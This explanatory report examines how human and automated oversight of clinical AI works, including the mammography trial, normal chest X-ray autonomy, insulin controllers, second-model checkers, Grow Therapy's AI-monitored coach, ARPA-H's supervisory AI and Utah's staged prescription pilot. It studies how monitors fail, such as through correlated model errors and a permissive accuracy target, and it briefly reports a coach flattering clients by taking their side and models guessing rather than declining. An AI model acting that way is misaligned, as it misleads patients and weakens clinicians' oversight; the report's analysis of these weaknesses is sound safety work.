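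Related methods control the error rate among completed cases, which is usually what a hospital wants, but they need a lot of data when errors have to be rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one completed case in 1,000 is wrong, a hospital needs about 3,000 completed test cases with no errors, and it must set the threshold before looking at them.

### AI scores in breast screening

MASAI, in Sweden, is the best trial of an AI score that decides how much human attention a case gets. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there, as in most of Europe. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

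In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. At the end of each reading, they also turned on marks that showed suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

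*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in the *Lancet* in January, reports the final results, which add the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

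| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The number of women called back rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

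The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. Some of the publicity, including Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers, made the result sound clearer than it is.

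Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, and Hernström and colleagues note that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial can't yet show how many.

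At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so it also did not test autonomous operation. The AI decided only whether a second radiologist was needed, so the first could still catch a cancer that the AI had given a low score. Because the software both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the sorting.

Large studies without random assignment have had similar results. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and about the same number were called back. In Denmark's national programme, the work of reading scans fell by about a third with AI, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

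*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated three ways of replacing radiologists with AI on 249,402 past mammograms, each with thresholds set to remove about half of the readings. Compared with double reading, sensitivity rose by 1.3 percentage points when the AI replaced both radiologists on the scans with the lowest and highest scores and left the uncertain ones in between to people, but fell by 1.6 points when it replaced the second radiologist on every scan.

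The choice of threshold matters a good deal. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an older study in which a low threshold removed 17% of the reading work and excluded 1% of the scans with cancer.

### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays come closer to real autonomy. Many of them show nothing wrong, so several companies and hospitals have tested AI that issues the report itself when it is confident that a scan is normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such systems. The table shows five of them, with the last two columns calculated from the review's figures:

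| Patients | Scans | Share cleared by the AI | Abnormal scans missed | Abnormal scans among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 1 in 1,250 |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 1 in 140 |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 1 in 20 |
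| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 1 in 13 |

The first two rows show why a hospital needs more than one measure of accuracy. Abnormal scans were about equally rare among those the AI cleared in India and the Emirates, but the Indian system missed a third of all abnormal scans, while the Emirati one missed 4%. Few of the scans the Indian system cleared were abnormal only because so few people in that population had anything wrong.

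The Danish system was much more cautious and missed fewer than 1% of abnormal scans, but it removed very little work, clearing 130 of the 1,529 scans. The review's figure of 28% is the share of normal scans it cleared.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Their strongest evidence is a Moscow study of 575,549 scans, led by the same researcher as the review. The AI cleared 54.8% of the scans and missed only 290 abnormal ones. But according to the review, all 260,058 scans that the AI flagged were abnormal, with no false alarms. That would mean that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had an abnormal chest X-ray, whereas the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The Moscow figure for specificity, at least, is therefore hard to believe. Only two of the 11 studies in the review followed patients forward in time, and the review rates five as having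 a high risk of bias.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They report that when developers push sensitivity above 99%, specificity falls to between 28% and 67%, so a third or more of normal scans still go to a radiologist. They add that "normal" has no agreed definition. An old rib fracture or the expected result of an operation might count as normal in one study and abnormal in another, which changes the share of scans removed from radiologists' workload and the number of errors.

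A correct "normal" report can also mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, but an AI given only the image has no information about the patient's smoking or symptoms. UK rules on medical radiation currently require a human operator to sign the report, so software can't issue one alone. Elsewhere in Europe, the company Oxipit already has approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays autonomously.

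### A chatbot that leaves the advice to a doctor

A system can pass one step of every case to a person, instead of passing on the uncertain cases. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested this with a version of AMIE that asks about symptoms and medical history by text chat but may not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI component screens each reply for medical advice and rewrites it up to three times if it finds any. After the chat, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

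In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, the researchers compared the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians, all working under the same restrictions. Independent physicians rated the results.

| | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice in the chat | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
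| Covered "red flag" symptoms | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseeing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, as the researchers acknowledge, because none of them had trained to take a history without giving advice.

The overseeing physicians took about 40% less time to review one of the AI's cases than physicians in an earlier study took to do a full text consultation. The saving is real but modest for a system that does the whole interview, and it rests on a comparison between two separate studies. The AI's notes were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review. Stutz and Harris (2025) add in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the overseeing physicians found the work mentally demanding.

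The review also did little to improve quality. According to the independent raters, the physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest several innocent explanations, including that the physicians had no training for the task and that they and the raters may have had different clinics in mind. Still, the break-even condition for reviewers predicts this pattern when the first answer is usually right.

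Because a physician approves every message, this is still case-by-case review, and its coverage is zero. The arrangement mainly lets the physician do the review at a convenient time. Google Research was more careful in a later study with real patients. A physician watched each chat over a live video call, ready to step in, which presumably saved no physician time.

### Confident errors

Passing only uncertain cases to a person fails when the AI is confident but wrong. Lowering the uncertainty threshold so that a person sees more cases doesn't help much, because these errors are mixed in with the easy cases. In the invented example, holding half of all requests for review still let two unsafe renewals through.

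Confident errors are especially likely with patients unlike those in the training data. A classifier trained to sort adult chest X-rays into normal and abnormal must give those two labels probabilities that add up to 100%. It has no third label for a child's chest or an implant missing from its training data, and it may give such a scan a 99% chance of being normal. The eye-screening AI in Punjab did something similar with ungradable images. Calibration won't reveal the problem if the past cases included no such patients.

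A missing fact has the same effect. If the record doesn't mention a pregnancy, every score the system calculates from it will be too low. Vedadi and colleagues found a case in which an AI wrote a note that left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have found the reasoning sound, because the error was visible only in the transcript.

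Developers can add a separate detector that compares each new case with the training data and passes unusual ones to a person, however confident the AI is. This helps with a scan from the wrong camera, but it is less useful for a patient who is unusual in ways their data doesn't show.

The simplest method with language models is to ask the model to say when it doesn't know. Current models vary widely in how well they do this. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In the firm's fall 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

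If a clinic escalated only the questions that a model declined, more than half of the failures of a model with a 59% rate would go unreviewed, compared with one in 25 for a model with a 4% rate. But the test measures factual recall, not clinical care, and a model that declines a question about a date may still misjudge a rash with confidence. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score of 0%.

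### Too many escalations

A clinic that worries about confident errors may set the threshold so low that it escalates too many cases. The rule treats c as fixed, but a doctor who has time for 30 proper reviews a day and receives 60 will either rush them or leave patients waiting.

Holding more requests may also make the reviews worse. The share of unsafe requests falls from 15% when the clinic in the example holds 585 requests to 2% when it holds 5,000. The doctor then has less reason to look closely at each one and could overlook unsafe requests that they would have caught in a shorter list.

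In breast screening, a few unnecessary escalations can use up all the time AI saves. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the effect of replacing one of the two radiologists in Norway's programme with AI. They allowed one minute of a radiologist's time for each reading and an hour for each woman called back. Dropping one reader therefore saves 1,000 minutes per 1,000 women, which 17 extra callbacks would cancel. In the Swedish trial, AI support led to only about 1.5 extra callbacks per 1,000 women, which would use up roughly a tenth of the saving at the Norwegian times.

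Halving the time spent reading screening mammograms would also free only 4.5% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres, because this reading takes up just 9% of it. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be the cancers it finds.

One way to reduce unnecessary escalations is to have a more capable model check flagged cases before a person does. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a ladder in which cheap models sort the cases, mid-priced ones look for problems, and the most capable model examines whatever they flag. Only unresolved or high-risk cases reach a person. They warn that sending cases straight from a mid-priced model to a person quickly overloads reviewers with false alarms. The idea is sensible, but the paper doesn't report a trial of it. Each model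 on the ladder can also dismiss a real problem, and models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

### Checking only the parts that matter

The rule for escalation also applies within a single document. A doctor who can't check everything in an AI-written letter can check the parts where an error would do the most harm, which Zabolotnii and colleagues call selective verification. If a clumsy sentence delays the next reader by half a minute and checking it takes a minute, c is greater than H, and the check isn't worthwhile even if the sentence is certain to be clumsy. A drug dose takes the same minute to check but may be worth checking even when the chance of error is one in 1,000.

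In the earlier example of referral letters, checking everything saved the clinic only 0.9 minutes per letter. Suppose the doctor checks only the doses, allergies and requested tests, which takes two minutes, and half of the necessary corrections are in those parts. The saving would then rise to 5.7 minutes. That is less than the 7.7 minutes saved by checking one letter in ten, but the doctor checks every dose.

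About one letter in ten would still go out with something the doctor would have changed, mostly in less important parts. But a doctor who checks only doses, allergies and tests may not notice a serious omission elsewhere in the letter, such as a missing reason for the referral.

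## Automatic checks on each output

Software can check every dose in every letter within seconds, which no doctor has time to do. An automatic check can run before an output takes effect or just after it, and it can block the output, replace it or pass the case to a person. For a patient who takes blood pressure tablets, the three main kinds might work like this:

| Check | Example | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
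|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Block any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy | Anything that breaks a written rule | A harmful order that breaks no rule, or a fact missing from the record |
| Runtime assurance | If home readings show blood pressure falling too low, go back to the last dose a doctor approved | A measured value that is heading out of safe bounds | Harm that nothing measures, or that shows up too late to reverse |
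| A second AI model | Another model reads the record and objects if the order doesn't fit | Errors that nobody wrote a rule for, including some omissions | Errors that both models make |

### Fixed rules

Hospitals used fixed rules to check drug orders long before they had language models. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares the order with lists of maximum doses, recorded allergies and drugs that interact. An AI's order can be checked the same way before it reaches the pharmacy. A rule produces the same result for the same order every time, and a pharmacist can read, test and correct it.

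A rule catches only the errors its developers specified. A rule that caps a drug's dose at 40 mg blocks an order for 400 mg but allows one for 40 mg, even if the patient should have 10 mg. Rules also depend on the patient's record, so an allergy the patient never mentioned can't trigger the allergy rule. For test results, developers can reduce this problem by requiring evidence that the order is safe. "Hold if the last potassium result was high" allows an order for a patient who has never had the test, while "hold unless there is a normal potassium result from the past three months" would block it.

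The clinic also has to decide what happens to a blocked order. If the AI gets to revise the order, it may produce one that passes the check but is still wrong, for example by lowering the dose when the drug itself was the mistake. Sending blocked orders to a person takes more time but avoids this.

Some developers rely more on rules. The US health research agency ARPA-H is funding companies, including UpDoc and Atman Health, to build an AI for heart patients. UpDoc separates the conversation with the patient from the authority to act. ARPA-H describes a rules system, built by clinicians, that compares every proposed action with approved protocols before the action happens. Atman Health also uses rules to make the clinical decisions. According to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), Atman's language model reads the records and talks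 to the patient, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria chooses drugs and doses. Heart failure suits this approach because patients need four classes of drug, which clinicians introduce and increase over months, and each step depends on blood pressure, kidney function and other test results that rules can use.

This design makes each decision easy to inspect, but the language model still supplies some of the facts. If it reads a potassium level of 5.6 as 4.6, the engine will apply a correct rule to the wrong number. There is no evidence yet of how often this happens. Atman plans to test the system at one hospital in "shadow mode", where nobody acts on its recommendations.

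Developers can go further and prove mathematically that the rule software meets its specification for every possible input. A proof could show, for instance, that a pump never delivers more than 10 units of insulin an hour, but not that 10 units is a safe limit for a particular patient or that the patient's recorded weight is correct.

### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance is for systems that act continually, such as aircraft and insulin pumps. A complex controller often performs better than a simple one, but engineers can't test it in every situation. So they keep both, and the simple one takes over when the complex one brings the system close to its safety limits. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version, called Simplex, in 2001. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers normally use sophisticated control software and can fall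 back on simpler software based on the older 747's.

The method works in a loop:

1. The complex controller, which may include AI, proposes an action.
2. A monitor, simple enough to test thoroughly, predicts where the action would take the system.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over until the system is well inside its limits again.

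The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a patient's blood glucose must not fall below a limit L. Insulin already injected will lower it by up to another d, and the complex controller could cause a further drop of u before the next check. The backup should then take over when glucose reaches:

L + d + u

With a limit of 70 mg/dL, d = 30 and u = 10, the monitor switches to the simple controller at 110 mg/dL. Waiting until 70 would be too late, because insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered. A larger margin is safer, but the simple controller then runs more of the time and the patient benefits less from the complex one.

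The backup must also be safe, and in medicine it is often unsafe to do nothing. An AI that adjusts heart drugs could fall back on the last dose a doctor approved, but that dose may be wrong if the patient's kidneys have since got worse. The method also needs a measurement, such as blood glucose, that gives warning of the harm.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much injected insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an algorithm and a pump, and adjusts the dose every few minutes without anyone's approval:

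1. The sensor sends a reading, say 150 mg/dL. The usual target range is 70 to 180.
2. The algorithm predicts the level half an hour ahead. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a simple forecast is 90.
3. The algorithm sets the dose to suit the forecast. Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, normally gives extra background insulin when the forecast is above 160 and less when it is below 112.5, so here it would give less.
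4. A maximum dose applies, whatever the algorithm calculates.
5. If the forecast drops below 70, the pump suspends delivery. With glucose falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, the forecast would be 60 and delivery would stop while the patient's actual level was still 150.
6. If the sensor fails, the system falls back on a simpler plan. Innolitics, in a summary of the documents for a rival system, Omnipod 5, reports that after 20 minutes without sensor data it gives no more than the background insulin programmed in advance.

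The fallback in the last step is a modest dose because several hours without insulin could be as dangerous as an overdose. The wearer still usually tells the system about meals and responds to its alarms.

In a 2013 randomised trial, Bergenstal and colleagues tested automatic suspension almost by itself in 247 patients who were prone to low glucose at night. The pump stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading crossed a low threshold. Over three months, patients with this simple rule had about a third fewer night-time lows than patients whose pumps didn't suspend, and their average glucose was no worse.

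In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested the complete Control-IQ system for six months in 168 people. Those who used it increased their time in the target range from 61% to 71%, while people with a sensor and pump but no automatic control stayed at 59%. The difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after a failure at the point where insulin enters the body. The algorithm can check the dose it orders, but it can't directly measure how much insulin the body receives.

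US requirements cover each link in this chain. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to provide clinical data that represent the intended patients, and to warn against use in children unless there is evidence that the controller is safe for them. Therapy must remain safe when the connection to the sensor or pump drops, and when data arrive outside the specified bounds. The controller must log its commands, malfunctions and alarms. It may normally use only glucose sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for the purpose. The rule doesn't set a maximum dose, so each manufacturer has to justify its own limits. FDA still applies the rule to new products, as its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for Medtronic's low-glucose software shows.

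Even so, when the agency authorised the first such controller, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed doses "can still occur", as MobiHealthNews reported. A reading that is wrong but plausible is the hardest fault to catch. Abbott recalled some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors because they gave falsely low readings, and by 7 January 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA. The recall notice mainly concerns people who eat too much or skip insulin because they believe the reading, but a controller that received a reading of 65 when the true level was 250 would also stop the insulin. A check for impossible values wouldn't catch the error, because 65 is a possible value, and the suspension rule that normally protects the patient would make things worse.

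### Infusion pumps and ignored alerts

Hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, also check doses by comparing the programmed dose with a library of usual doses. Many of their limits are soft, meaning the pump gives a warning that the nurse can dismiss. Nurses can't override the hard limits.

Soft limits allow for patients who need unusual doses. A cancer patient who has taken morphine for months may need a dose that would stop another patient's breathing, and a hard limit low enough to protect the other patient would leave the cancer patient in pain. But if most warnings concern doses that are unusual but correct, nurses learn to dismiss them, and the rare warning about a tenfold error looks much like the rest.

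Rothschild and colleagues tested such pumps on heart surgery patients in a controlled trial published in 2005. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings switched on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nurses often overrode the warnings, and bypassed the drug library about a quarter of the time. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors using ordering software also overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

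The trial is old, and better drug libraries may have improved the results since. It still suggests that a limit works best when it can't be overridden, or when it produces so few warnings that people read them. An insulin algorithm can't override the pump's maximum dose, and an AI that orders drugs shouldn't be able to override its limits either. A person can grant exceptions for patients who need them.

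### A second AI model as the checker

A second model can look for mistakes that nobody anticipated, such as a letter that recommends stopping a drug the patient has never taken. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. The checker flags some of the errors, along with 5% of the correct outputs:

| | Checker catches 90% of errors | Checker catches 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
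| Errors flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 50 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Cases sent to a person | 585 | 545 |
| Share of those cases that are real errors | 15% | 9% |

With the better checker, a person reads 585 cases instead of 10,000, which takes about ten hours instead of 167 at one minute per case. But about 85% of the flagged cases are false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overturns one correct output in 200, would leave 36 of the 90 flagged errors uncorrected and add two or three new ones. The checker also fails to flag ten errors, so about 48 outputs would be wrong in total.

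If the same reviewer read all 10,000 outputs, about 90 would end up wrong. Most of the improvement comes from showing the reviewer fewer correct outputs that they could wrongly change. Full review would miss slightly fewer of the AI's own errors, 40 instead of 46, so it could still be better where those errors are much worse than needless changes.

The column for the weaker checker shows what happens if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. They may have learned the same outdated guideline, or may read an ambiguous note the same way. The checker then misses 50 errors instead of ten, and the false alarms take nearly as much time as before.

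Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both models judge whether each of 10,000 orders is safe. The first model is wrong on 1% of them and the checker on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on five orders. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.2, both are wrong on about 48. So even a weak correlation can make the checker miss about half of the first model's 100 errors.

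Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their written verdicts. Medical errors are rarer and may overlap more or less than this. The models in the study judged the statements separately. The overlap could well be greater when one model reviews another's finished answer, because the reviewer may accept an error that comes with a persuasive explanation.

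Buying the checker from a different company may help only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal signals, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9% of false statements in mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a hospital would do better to choose a checker for its accuracy on the task than for its maker.

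Other research finds that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident grading errors.

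A hospital can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each model two opposite questions. If both models agree that a dose is too high for a patient and also agree that it is not too high, they share an error. But this check can't distinguish two models that confidently give the same wrong answer from two that are right. To measure such errors, the hospital needs cases with known answers, including real mistakes by the first model.

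Giving the checker different information may help more. In the earlier case, where a chatbot's note left out a patient's abdominal pain, a checker would have needed to read the whole conversation, not just the note, to have a chance of noticing the omission.

### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients an AI coach to talk to between sessions and uses AI to check the coach. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used a three-layer system to oversee 352,649 conversations with the coach over ten months without a clinician approving each reply.

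Before release, psychologists write the coach's instructions, which rule out diagnosis, advice on medication and help in a crisis. The company then tests each new version in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a drug.

A separate language model reads each message from the client for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. For milder concerns, the coach asks about safety and suggests support. For serious ones, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again.

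Afterwards, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians read some of the conversations, giving priority to those that involved a safety event, scored low or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of those the system didn't flag.

In this review, clinicians noticed that the live safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach was taking the client's side in arguments with other people, and did so more as the conversation went on. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and its scores improved. The live safety model checks what the client writes for signs of danger, so it was unlikely to catch bad advice from the coach.

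The main result is that clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the automatic scorer had flagged as in the others. The scorer is clearly better than chance, but the figure doesn't show how many bad conversations it finds. If x is the share of conversations flagged, and the ratio of four holds throughout, the share of all bad conversations that the scorer flags is:

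4x / (1 + 3x)

The scorer finds only 17% of the bad conversations if it flags 5% of all conversations, and 63% if it flags 30%. Scult and colleagues write that the scorer captures "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but they don't report how many conversations it flagged.

They also don't report how many conversations the safety model paused, how many a clinician read, or how many crises the model missed. They didn't measure whether clients got better. An AI judged that clients used more hopeful language by the end of 62% of conversations, but there was no comparison group. Four of the five researchers work for the company or advise it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026), an earlier white paper by some of the same people, more cautiously calls the company's data "early signals, not clinical proof".

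The number of missed crises matters most for clients who use the coach's private mode. Therapists can normally read their clients' conversations, but in private mode they receive only the messages the system flags as possible safety concerns, according to Grow Therapy's help page. If the safety model misses a suicidal message there, the therapist won't see it. Researchers at Stanford plan to use flagged cases from the coach to test how often leading AI models respond harmfully to people in crisis. That study should be valuable, but it can't show what the screening missed, because its cases come from conversations the screening caught.

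### ARPA-H's plan for a supervisory AI

The most ambitious plan for AI that checks AI is ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme from ARPA-H. Three companies (Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc) are each building an agent that would manage heart failure between clinic visits, including changing some prescriptions itself. Stanford University is building a supervisory AI to monitor these agents.

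ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), a call for applications, aims to move beyond having clinicians approve outputs before they take effect. A supervisory AI would let an action proceed, send it to a clinician or, if the agent's reasoning deteriorated, order a hard stop and switch the agent to a safe mode. The plan thus combines a second AI with a form of runtime assurance.

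Stanford's design uses all three kinds of effort, from least to most demanding. A filter picks out unusual cases, written rules then screen the recommendation, and a more powerful AI researches the hardest cases and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim. In *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026), Euan Ashley, a cardiologist and one of the project's leaders, explains that several treatments may be acceptable for the same patient, so the supervisor concentrates on detecting the smaller number of wrong ones. Ashley also describes it as a tool to assist physicians, which sounds more modest than ARPA-H's aim.

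ARPA-H requires teams in the programme to train the supervisor independently of the agents it checks, partly so that it doesn't simply agree with them. But it excludes proposals to build a foundation model (the large general model underneath such systems) from scratch, so the supervisor and the agents will start from existing models. Those models may have learned some of the same mistakes before the separate training begins.

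ARPA-H's targets also need careful interpretation. By the end of the second year, the supervisor's "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent" should be above 95%, and the agent's serious error rate should be below 3%. If the 95% is the share of all verdicts that are right, a supervisor that approved everything would pass, because more than 97% of the agent's actions would be free of serious errors. Separate targets for the share of dangerous actions caught and the share of safe actions stopped would avoid this problem.

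ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026 and had reported no results on its programme page as of early December. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently, at first with synthetic patients. The companies must submit an application to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts. Randomised studies at large health systems are due to follow, so they are unlikely to begin before late 2028. These studies will compare the agents with usual care and count hospital admissions and deaths. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the programme, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the agents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

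## Removing human review in stages

Scope limits, escalation and automatic checks can all fail in ways that appear only with real patients, so they are safest to try while a clinician still approves every output. In a staged release, clinicians first approve each output before it takes effect, then review outputs soon after they take effect, and finally read only a sample. Each step saves clinicians more time but lets more errors reach patients before anyone notices, so the results of one stage have to justify moving to the next.

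Utah has the best-documented example. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a "regulatory sandbox", which waives a particular state rule for one company for a limited time while the company reports data. In January 2026, Doctronic, which offers a free AI health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors, began using AI to process prescription renewals in Utah.

### From request to pharmacy

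The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025 despite the title. A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. This also stops people from opening several accounts to collect the same drug.
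2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
4. The AI asks about eight things: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other drugs and supplements, recent illnesses and blood tests, allergies, and symptoms related to the drug or the condition.
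5. If a renewal fits the guidelines, the AI sends an order for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. If not, the case goes to a physician.

The AI may renew only drugs on a list of 192, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, vitamins and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can refer it to one. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. At launch, patients paid $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

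### Three phases

The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Autonomous operation therefore begins in phase two, although physicians still read everything.

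The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it. But it sets no pass mark for any of these, so the state has to decide later what counts as good enough.

Later accounts describe the phases differently. In April, the state wrote that physicians would review phase two renewals "soon after" the AI issued them, and KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) also describes review after the fact. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two. Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, rather than 250 patients overall. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary,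 describes 250 reviews per class followed directly by 10% sampling.

The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, most of the first 250 patients could have been taking blood pressure tablets, and the AI could then have started renewing blood thinners unsupervised after handling only a few of those renewals. The signed list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two.

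It is unclear whether any group had reached phase two by December 2026. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one about seven months after it began. The state can extend the agreement, whose first term ended in October, but its FAQ doesn't report a decision. Under the last confirmed arrangement, a physician approves every renewal.

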